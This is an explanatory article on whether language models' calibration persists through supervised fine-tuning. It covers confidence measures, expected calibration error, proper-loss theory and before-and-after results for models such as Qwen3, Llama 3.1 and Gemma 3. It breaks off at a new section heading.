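# Does a language model's calibration survive supervised fine-tuning, and can it be predicted from pretraining?

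## What does it mean for a model's calibration to persist?

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. When the text is a question, those probabilities can measure the model's confidence in an answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. A model that gives 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers and gets about 800 of them right is well calibrated on that set. After pretraining, the first round of training, models are often close to well calibrated on question answering. Developers then train them further before release, which may not preserve that calibration.

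### From pretraining to release

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. Developers train the model on a huge body of text to predict each next token. The penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, continues a text very well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, calls this "knowledge without behavior".

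Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model the behaviour developers want by training it to reproduce example responses to prompts. When the examples are instructions, this is called instruction tuning. The objectives in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) show that SFT differs little from pretraining in form. SFT still rewards the model for giving high probability to the next token, but it counts only the tokens of the response, which the model predicts given the prompt.

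After SFT, training usually no longer teaches the model to imitate examples. In preference optimisation, a human or a small model that predicts human preferences judges responses, and training pushes the model towards those that score higher. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and training reinforces those that earn a reward. For mathematics or code, the reward can depend simply on whether the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the two approaches by using human preferences as the reward.

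Real pipelines differ in which of these stages they include and in what order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its training began with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and a stage on long documents. Then came SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference optimisation (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). *What Broke & Why* notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning. Even Olmo 3's base model has been trained on instructions and worked reasoning, which its developers deliberately included in the midtraining data.

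So "the tuned model" can mean the model after SFT or after a later stage. If a released chat model is worse calibrated than its base model, the damage may come from SFT, a later stage, or both. Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 include separate checkpoints for each stage, so researchers can study SFT alone. Many other releases include only the base model and the final chat model.

### Calibration, and where the confidence comes from

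Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the usual definition: among the predictions with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. In symbols,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every *p* that occurs. This is a property of a set of answers, and no single answer can have it. A model is overconfident where its accuracy falls short of its confidence, and underconfident where accuracy exceeds it.

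Calibration is also separate from accuracy. A model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Two models can also both be right 90% of the time while only one of them has lower confidence in its wrong answers.

Benchmarks usually come with correct answers, but confidence is harder to measure because no single quantity in a language model represents it. The simplest measure is the probability the model gives each answer option. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) gives the model a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, lists the choices with the labels (A), (B) and (C), and takes the probability of each label as the next token. If (B) is George Washington and gets 0.85, the model's confidence in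 that answer is 0.85. The labels are needed because, without a list of choices, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability even though they are the same answer.

For open questions without answer choices, the same paper introduces P(True). The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer, which may be the model's own, and an instruction to judge whether that answer is true or false. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) gives the formula for P(True) as the probability of "True" as the next token divided by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False".

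Confidence can also be measured by agreement among sampled answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question many times, use a second model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and count how often each answer occurs. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all count as the same answer. If seven of ten replies are Paris and the rest are split between Rome and Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.7.

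Finally, one can ask the model how confident it is, which gives its stated confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had models write a probability next to their answer or pick a phrase from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They turned the phrases into numbers using a survey of 123 people. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly between 0 and 1. Stated confidence is the only one of these readings that a person chatting with a model normally sees.

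The readings don't agree, and there is no reason to expect them to. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three of them for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 very hard science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, those differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the three is reliable enough to use alone.

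The prompt can matter as much as the method. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five instruction-tuned models on four datasets and computed the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, which avoids penalizing long answers. The average was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when the same answers followed the prompt that had produced them. The first figure is far below the models' typical accuracy and the second is above it. A comparison that gives the pretrained model one prompt and the tuned model another could therefore show a large "effect of fine-tuning" that is partly an effect of the prompt.

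### Putting a number on the error

The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence; in each bin take the absolute difference between the share of right answers and the mean confidence; then average the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

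where bin *b* holds *n_b* of the *N* answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It answers 60 with confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, and answers the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 26 right. Its accuracy in the first bin is 48/60 = 0.80, which is 0.10 below its confidence. Its accuracy in the second is 26/40 = 0.65, which is 0.05 above. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the questions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

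The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, so the two gaps partly cancel when averaged. Its mean confidence over all 100 answers is 0.78 and its accuracy is 0.74. Comparing only these averages gives an error of 0.04, half the ECE. The gap between the averages can never exceed the ECE, and it equals the ECE when the model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin.

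As the example suggests, ECE depends on how the answers are sorted into bins, and papers compute it differently. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and count only the model's top choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and count all four options of each question, so a low probability on a wrong option also affects the score. Tian and colleagues average squared differences. An ECE of 0.10 in one paper is therefore not the same quantity as 0.10 in another, and values from before and after tuning can be safely compared only if they were computed with the same procedure.

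ECE also doesn't measure whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave confidence 0.74 to each of the 100 answers would have an ECE of zero, the best possible score. Many papers therefore add the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which penalises both poor calibration and a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score in the example is 0.194.

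### Level, rank and ordering

Even for a fixed measure of calibration, "calibration persists through fine-tuning" can mean at least three things, and a model can satisfy one and badly fail another.

Persistence of level, the most literal kind, means that the size of a model's calibration error stays about the same. For example, a model with an ECE of 0.05 before tuning still has an ECE near 0.05 afterwards.

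Rank persists when the models in a group that scored higher on confidence or calibration before tuning still score higher afterwards. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation across the group.

Ordering persists within a single model if its higher-confidence answers are still more likely to be right after fine-tuning. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Kadavath and colleagues describe it as "indifferent to calibration", which makes it useful here for measuring ordering separately from calibration.

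Suppose tuning leaves the 100 answers above unchanged but raises the confidence of the first group from 0.9 to 0.95 and of the second from 0.6 to 0.90. The AUROC stays at about 0.59 because the first group still has higher confidence than the second, but the ECE rises from 0.08 to 0.19. Tuning can therefore preserve the ordering of confidences without preserving their level. If tuning instead gave every answer the flat 0.74 from above, the calibration error would be zero but the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

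Rank and level come apart in the same way, and this is the easier mistake to make, because a high correlation looks so much like good news. Here are three models, each with an accuracy of 0.70 both before and after tuning:

| Model | Mean confidence before | Gap before | Mean confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

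The correlation between confidence before and after tuning is exactly 1. Correlation depends on how far each model lies from its group's average, so adding 0.15 to every model's confidence doesn't change it. Someone who chose A for its pretraining score would have chosen the best of the three tuned models, but A's gap after tuning would be larger than the gap that C, the worst candidate, had before tuning.

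The example holds accuracy fixed because ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, point out that if a model gives every answer the same confidence *q* and has accuracy *a*, its ECE is |*a* − *q*|. An overconfident model can therefore improve its ECE by getting more answers right, even if its confidence stays the same. Across 40 comparisons between models, they found a correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE, and the model with the better raw ECE often no longer scored better once they controlled for accuracy.

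Calibration depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and tuning usually changes accuracy too, by different amounts for different models. If one model has confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.65, and another has confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.80, the second is more confident but better calibrated, because its confidence is closer to its accuracy. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) correlates mean confidence before and after SFT over nine pretraining data mixtures. This correlation is evidence about whether the ranking by confidence persists, and weaker evidence about whether the ranking by calibration error does.

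In real models, the level of calibration error and the ranking of models can both change. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.043 for the pretrained Qwen3 4B and 0.242 for its released instruction-tuned version in chat format. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same comparison gave 0.057 and 0.109. Qwen3 4B thus went from the better calibrated of the two models to the worse, though the training of both released versions included more than SFT.

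### Who needs which kind

Developers make many decisions about training data before fine-tuning. A data mixture (the proportions of web text, code and reference works in the pretraining set) takes a lot of compute to test at full size. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes the common workaround of optimising the mixture on a small proxy model, then using it in the main run. According to Fan and colleagues, such decisions often rest on pretraining benchmarks alone. When Ettinger and colleagues developed Olmo 3's base model, they ran experiments of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens. They also checked how well models trained on candidate midtraining mixes responded to later training, so they did not rely on pretraining benchmarks alone.

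Those checks concern capability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense searched the public reports for recent models from nine families, including Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. GPT-4's earlier report did include them. A developer who wanted a well-calibrated product but could compare only pretrained candidates would have to assume that their calibration ranking would stay the same after fine-tuning.

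People who use a model's confidence get it from the tuned model. Tian and colleagues consider a system that sends low-confidence answers to an expert. In a chain of AI agents, confidence can determine whether the system acts, asks the user or stops. Suppose a system sends every answer with confidence below 0.8 to a person. With the original confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, the person receives 40 of the 100 answers, and 12 wrong answers go unreviewed. After the confidences shift to 0.95 and 0.90, the person receives none, and all 26 wrong answers go unreviewed.

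Moving the threshold to 0.93 would restore the old split exactly, because the ordering survived. But finding that number requires checking a sample of the tuned model's answers. A reviewer with time for 40 answers could skip the threshold and start from the least confident. But a user who acts on a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being correct needs the level to have persisted too.

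## Why are pretrained models calibrated, and when should fine-tuning keep them so?

Pretraining penalises a model only for giving a low probability to the token that came next. The model is not trained on whether its confidence in an answer is justified, so its calibration is a by-product. The best available explanation of this calibration starts from the form of the penalty. SFT applies the same penalty to different data, so the explanation is also relevant to what fine-tuning should preserve.

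### A penalty with its minimum at the true probability

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty on those questions is

$$-0.6\,\ln 0.7 - 0.4\,\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

With 60% confidence in the same answers, the average penalty would be 0.673, the lowest possible for any confidence level. Statisticians call a penalty a proper loss if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Cross-entropy, the −log *p* penalty, is a proper loss, and so is the squared difference used in the Brier score.

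Some sensible-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty were 1 minus the probability the model gives to the right answer, then for an answer that is right 60% of the time, the average penalty at confidence *v* would be 0.6(1 − *v*) + 0.4*v*, or 0.6 − 0.2*v*. That is lowest at *v* = 1, so training would push the model to be certain of that answer.

Minimizing a proper loss still doesn't guarantee calibration, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* The predictor with the lowest possible loss gives the true probabilities, so it is calibrated. But a real model can represent only some functions, and the one with the lowest loss among those may be miscalibrated. Their example is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Half of the data points are in class 0, spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half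 are in class 1, spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0.5 everywhere between −1 and 1, but the fitted curve rises across that range and is badly miscalibrated. A flat line at 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs, such as replacing every 0.7 with 0.6, lowers its expected loss. The loss must be strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability minimises it in expectation. To see why the result holds, consider all the cases where the prediction is *v*. If the predictor is calibrated, *v* is the true frequency among them, so replacing it can't reduce the loss. If it isn't, the true frequency differs from *v* for some *v*, and predicting that frequency instead reduces the loss. A predictor can therefore be calibrated without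 being accurate or close to the best possible.

The incentive to correct small errors is weak, though. In the example above, correcting an overconfidence of 10 points lowers the loss by 0.023 per question, while correcting one of 5 points lowers it by only 0.005. The reduction is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so a model may still have a noticeable calibration error even when correcting it would barely lower the loss.

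### From single tokens to whole answers

In a multiple-choice question, confidence is the probability of a single token, which the model can adjust directly. For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues group replies by meaning and define confidence as the total probability of a group. No single number in the network's output corresponds to that total.

To extend the argument to this case, they first define a correction. For each level of confidence *c*, they choose a number τ(*c*) between −1 and 1. The correction multiplies the probability of every reply in the most likely group by e^τ(*c*), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Lowering 70% to 60% takes a multiplier of about 0.643. The 0.70 for Paris becomes 0.45 and the 0.30 for everything else stays at 0.30, so rescaling gives Paris 0.45/0.75, or 60%.

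In their central theorem, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such correction lowers its expected loss. The theorem applies to every model, every way of grouping replies and every distribution of questions. Because it holds however the model was trained, it can't show by itself that any actual model is calibrated.

Applying the theorem to real models requires assuming that pretraining has already made every easily learned correction that would lower the loss. This is a conjecture, though a related theorem gives it some support. If small networks can express a set of corrections, then none of those corrections can improve the network with the lowest loss among slightly larger ones. Actual training isn't guaranteed to find that network. Still, the assumption is fairly modest, since it requires only that training has made the easy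 improvements, and developers use a great deal of computing power to lower the loss by small amounts.

It remains to ask which corrections are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris less likely overall it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the adjustment has a simple form. Each candidate token's probability gets multiplied by

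$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

and rescaled, where *g* is the chance that the reply will end up in the most likely group if it continues with that token. In the example, e^τ − 1 is −0.357. Starting with "Rome" rules out Paris, so *g* is 0 and the multiplier is 1. Starting with "Paris" makes *g* equal to 1 and the multiplier 0.643. Starting with "It's" leaves the chance of Paris at 70%, for a multiplier of 0.75. After rescaling, "Rome" becomes a third more likely, "Paris" a seventh less likely, and "It's" exactly as likely as before, because the choice between cities comes later in that reply.

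A model that can compute *g* as it writes therefore needs only a little extra arithmetic to apply the correction. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a small addition to the network could represent the correction, but whether training would find it is again conjecture.

Researchers can test one implication of this argument, which is that a model trained with cross-entropy should be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its answers before writing anything, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. This is easy when the question asks for the capital of France, but with a sum that takes ten lines of working, the model may have to do the working before it can predict its result.

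### Testing the condition

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models). Each prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. TriviaQA and SimpleQA used only the first two styles. They drew 50 replies to each question and measured calibration error with a variant of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins.

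Nearly all of the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. The released instruction-tuned versions often weren't, and they mostly erred towards overconfidence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the pretrained Qwen3 8B had a calibration error of 0.017 for phrases and 0.031 for sentences, against 0.947 and 0.507 for the released version. An error of 0.947 means the released model's 50 replies to a question nearly always agreed, and the answer they agreed on was nearly always marked wrong. This setting is extreme because competition problems are hard to solve without working. Qwen models were also especially prone to writing long replies when asked for a phrase, and the researchers discarded those replies.

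They also tested the condition itself. For each of five pretrained Qwen2.5 models, they trained a small add-on, a LoRA adapter, to output the model's own distribution of final answers to GSM8K questions straight from the question. They then compared the adapter's remaining error with the original model's calibration error for each model and answer style. Calibration was good where the adapter could learn the distribution and poor where it couldn't, which happened with chains of thought and with the smallest model answering in sentences.

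This probe doesn't require correct answers, so in principle a developer could use it to predict whether a pretrained model is calibrated on unlabelled questions. But the evidence is 15 data points from one model family and one dataset, and much of the pattern is a difference between chain-of-thought responses and all the others. The probe is also of little use for models that have had preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, because the theory makes no prediction about them.

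The most informative comparison for fine-tuning comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who tested the pretrained Mistral 7B, a version with only SFT, and a version with SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. That fits the theory, because pretraining and SFT use a proper loss for the model's output probabilities and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one model lineage and one SFT recipe, and it doesn't establish that SFT did no harm to calibration.

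In their November 2025 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues wrote that "RL instruction-tuning" systematically breaks calibration. In the ICLR 2026 version, they attribute the damage to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The newer wording fits the evidence better, since most of the released models they tested had gone through several kinds of training. With that wording, the paper can't be cited as showing that only the later stages do harm.

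### When the model reasons first

A chain of thought tends to break the condition, because its purpose is to reach an answer the model couldn't have given immediately. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the calibration error of the pretrained Qwen3 8B rose to 0.203 when it wrote out its reasoning. The model was well calibrated on the same dataset when it answered immediately, so the difficulty of the mathematics doesn't explain the increase.

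Pretrained models are underconfident when they reason. Suppose 30 of 50 replies to a question reach the right total and the other 20 contain slips that lead to various wrong totals. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it, measured as its share of the replies, is only 60%. If most questions go this way, accuracy approaches 100% while confidence stays far lower. The instruction-tuned versions were also underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned, but overconfident on the harder competition problems.

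The same reasoning could look underconfident when judged by agreement between replies but overconfident when judged by the probability of each reply's answer token. Once a model has written its reasoning, the final answer mostly follows from it, so the answer token may have a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled 64 replies per question from models before reinforcement learning and counted how often the final decision had a probability above 0.99. It concludes that standard reinforcement learning on correct answers can't repair calibration, because the final decisions in the replies available to reinforce already have very high probabilities.

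Results also depend on when in the reply confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares confidence before, during and after the chain of thought. A model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before reasoning, but its confidence after reasoning was the most useful for picking out reliable replies. SFT on a teacher's reasoning left finished replies with overlapping levels of confidence, apparently because they all followed the teacher's patterns. Selecting replies depends on how well confidence ranks them, and after reasoning, reinforcement learning produced a better ranking than SFT.

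### What should hold after SFT

The argument for pretraining also applies to SFT, with the tuning set in place of the pretraining data. If, after SFT, no easy correction would lower the model's loss on new examples like those in the tuning set, the model should be calibrated on such examples. This holds even if the pretrained model wasn't, so SFT could improve calibration. The theory does not strictly predict that the pretrained model's calibration persists.

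Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a similar argument and report an experiment that fits it. They started from the released Qwen3 4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three separate ways on the same data from seven benchmark tasks. For classification tasks they used option probabilities. For mathematics and trivia they used a yes-or-no version of P(True), and the training data included these self-checks. The averages over the seven tasks were:

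| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After further SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After further DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the small improvements in expected calibration error (ECE) from reinforcement learning and DPO to higher accuracy, but accuracy can't explain all of the improvement from SFT. On TriviaQA without supporting documents, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5% while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.050, so the model's confidence must have moved closer to its actual accuracy.

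The improvement made confidence thresholds usable again. One system looked up documents whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Before SFT, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were near 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

The other two methods, reinforcement learning and DPO, don't push a model towards calibration in the same way. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer. If it chooses the first with probability *v*, its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2*v*, which is highest at *v* = 1. The best policy therefore gives probability 1 to an answer that is right only 60% of the time. DPO rewards widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses,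 relative to where the model began, and also doesn't require the resulting probabilities to match any frequency.

This evidence is strong, but it supports only a limited claim. Xie and colleagues tested the model on the tasks they had tuned it for, and for mathematics and trivia they had also trained it to make the judgement from which they measured its confidence. General instruction tuning has neither advantage, and SFT can do harm in that setting. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that SFT alone raised the rate of confident errors in the Tülu 3 family from 0.28% to 1.16%. The proper-loss argument allows for that result in several ways.

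### Questions unlike the tuning data

The loss in supervised fine-tuning depends only on the tuning examples, so it doesn't penalise a change that improves the fit to those examples but damages calibration on exam questions.

Suppose the tuning questions are easy, and the pretrained model is right on 90% of the answers it gives 70% confidence. Raising its confidence to 90% lowers the loss and improves calibration on those questions. If the model can't tell easy questions from harder ones, or training doesn't reward it for distinguishing them, it will make the same adjustment on a benchmark where its 70% answers were right 70% of the time. It will then be overconfident by 20 points on those answers, with no improvement in accuracy.

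Strictly, the theory covers only questions from the distribution a model was trained on, and nobody pretrains a model on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretraining data is broad enough for models to behave as if it included most ordinary question sets. To be calibrated on each of several kinds of question, a model must also be able to tell them apart. Otherwise, overconfidence on one kind could cancel underconfidence on another. Nakkiran and colleagues expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, where the usual answer on the web may be wrong. A tuning set is much narrower than a pretraining set, so more of the questions people later ask will fall outside it.

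*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) explains the harm from SFT in these terms, treating the tuning set as familiar data and the benchmark as unfamiliar data. It also suggests a possible mechanism inside the network. Earlier work links good calibration on unfamiliar data to varied internal representations of inputs, and fine-tuning tends to make those representations more alike. The paper hasn't shown that this loss of variety is what damages calibration in language models.

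A fine-tuned model isn't necessarily poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* found that SFT gave much better calibration than reinforcement learning, even on data outside the tuning distribution. But the theory doesn't guarantee good calibration on such data, and the comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't show that SFT preserves the pretrained model's calibration.

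### Many passes over a small set

A model is calibrated on new questions only if no correction to its probabilities would lower its loss on them, but training lowers the loss on the training set. This difference hardly matters in pretraining, because the dataset is enormous and the model may see most of it only once. It can matter in fine-tuning, where the dataset may be small enough for the model to memorise over several passes.

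Suppose again that a model answers yes-or-no questions with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. After enough passes over the tuning set, it reproduces every reference answer, and raising its confidence to 99% brings its training loss almost to zero. It is still right 70% of the time on new questions, so if the higher confidence carries over to them, its average loss there rises from 0.61 to 1.39. Lowering its confidence back to 70% would reduce that loss, but training has no access to the examples that would show this.

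Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets perfectly, was overconfident. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* reaches a compatible conclusion, that models with similar error rates on training and test data are well calibrated. It therefore suggests that adding data or using a smaller model should help.

A developer can limit the damage to calibration by stopping fine-tuning before the loss on held-out text starts to rise. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, people who train language models usually do this, while people who trained image classifiers watched the error rate and often kept training as the test loss got worse. Someone who picks an SFT checkpoint by its benchmark accuracy may also train past the point where the loss starts to rise.

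The effect on ordering is less predictable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked seven confidence scores through SFT, using a measure on which 0 means a score is no better than chance at identifying bad outputs. On the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, average token probability rose from 0.064 to 0.364 after one pass, then slipped to 0.345 by the end of training. Another score fell from 0.094 to −0.039 and then to −0.238. Additional passes can therefore barely change the usefulness of one confidence score while making another misleading, even in the same model on the same task.

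### One reference response where several are valid

Suppose a sentence has two equally good translations, and the pretrained model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the tuning set contained many translations of that sentence, half of each kind, the loss would be lowest when the model kept those probabilities. Usually the set contains only one translation, so the loss on that example is lowest when the model gives that translation a probability of 1. Repeated passes over the data push the model towards this, which can double the probability it gives the translation without making its translations any better.

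*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much data a model needs to learn a spread of answers from single examples. Models were trained to output values drawn at random from a specified distribution. In one version, every example gave the full target probabilities for each next token. In the other, which is closer to ordinary SFT, every example was a single draw, and training had to revisit each prompt with fresh draws and use roughly ten times as many updates. Ordinary SFT repeats the same response on every pass, so the model never trains on the alternatives.

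A very large tuning set doesn't solve the problem if its responses all come from one source with fixed habits. If a teacher model always chooses the same one of the two translations, that translation's frequency in the data is 100%, and a student minimizes a proper loss by matching that frequency.

Grouping replies by meaning removes this inflation when the alternatives mean the same thing, because their combined probability doesn't change, but not when they are different answers. Suppose a teacher always gives its most likely answer and is right 60% of the time. A student that predicts the teacher's answer with 95% confidence may be perfectly calibrated about what the teacher would write, but it is overconfident by 35 percentage points about what is true.

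Label smoothing counteracts the pressure to give the reference token a probability of 1. It sets that token's target slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, label smoothing lowered ECE for every combination of model and tuning set, with little loss of accuracy. But it doesn't distinguish valid alternatives from invalid ones, so it can reduce excess confidence without restoring the pretrained model's spread of answers.

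## How much calibration does fine-tuning cost, and what decides it?

In theory, fine-tuning can worsen a model's calibration, improve it or leave it unchanged, so researchers have to measure what usually happens. The simplest way is to compare released models with the pretrained models they came from. On exam questions, calibration error usually rises after fine-tuning, by 0.02 to more than 0.3. The result depends on the pretrained model, the tuning data and how researchers measure confidence.

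### Six models before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took a smaller and a larger model from each of three families and measured their option probabilities on MMLU. They wanted to separate two changes that usually come together. A released model normally receives its input in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins, while a pretrained model gets plain text. They therefore tested each tuned model twice, once in chat format and once with the same plain prompt as its pretrained version. The expected calibration errors (ECE) were:

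| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning raised the average ECE by 0.13, and the chat template raised it by another 0.03. On plain prompts, the increase from tuning ranged from 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average increase from tuning would be 0.09. Accuracy rose in all six pairs, by 3.7 percentage points on average, so worse answers can't explain the higher ECE. The models' confidence rose more than their accuracy.

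Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their scores as covering all four options of each question, but the numbers fit scores computed on the chosen answer alone. In chat format, Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.416. The worst possible Brier score at that accuracy is about 0.35, below the reported score, if it is averaged over four options whose probabilities add up to at most 1. If only the chosen answer is scored, a model with the same accuracy that was certain every time would have a Brier score and an ECE of 0.419, very close to the reported figures. Gemma 3 4B therefore seems to have given nearly every answer it chose a probability close to 1, right or wrong.

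The test set was probably small, too. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the results are multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, or five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically get an ECE of around 0.05 by chance. Most of the pretrained models scored about that, so the differences between them mean little. Qwen3 4B's small lead over Llama 3.1 70B before tuning could be chance, and so could Llama 3.1 70B's 0.02 increase on plain prompts. The increases of 0.1 or more are far too large to be explained by chance.

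### How much of the cost comes from the chat template

The template's share is small on MMLU but looks much larger on open factual questions, where the model writes the answer itself. *The Alignment Paradox* counts confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, over 22,267 questions. Confidence is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
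|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Removing the chat template eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama, so for Qwen and Llama most of the extra errors appeared only in chat format. The changed weights clearly matter too, because the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones when both got plain prompts. The paper concludes from this that the weights account for most of the increase, but the template results suggest otherwise for Qwen and Llama. The percentages are rough, because the paper's main results give different counts for some of the same models.

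The total loss of calibration was also larger on these questions than on MMLU. Across five pairs, ECE rose from 0.02–0.10 to 0.26–0.40. But accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in every pair, which alone could account for up to a third of the average increase in ECE.

### Answers in the model's own turn

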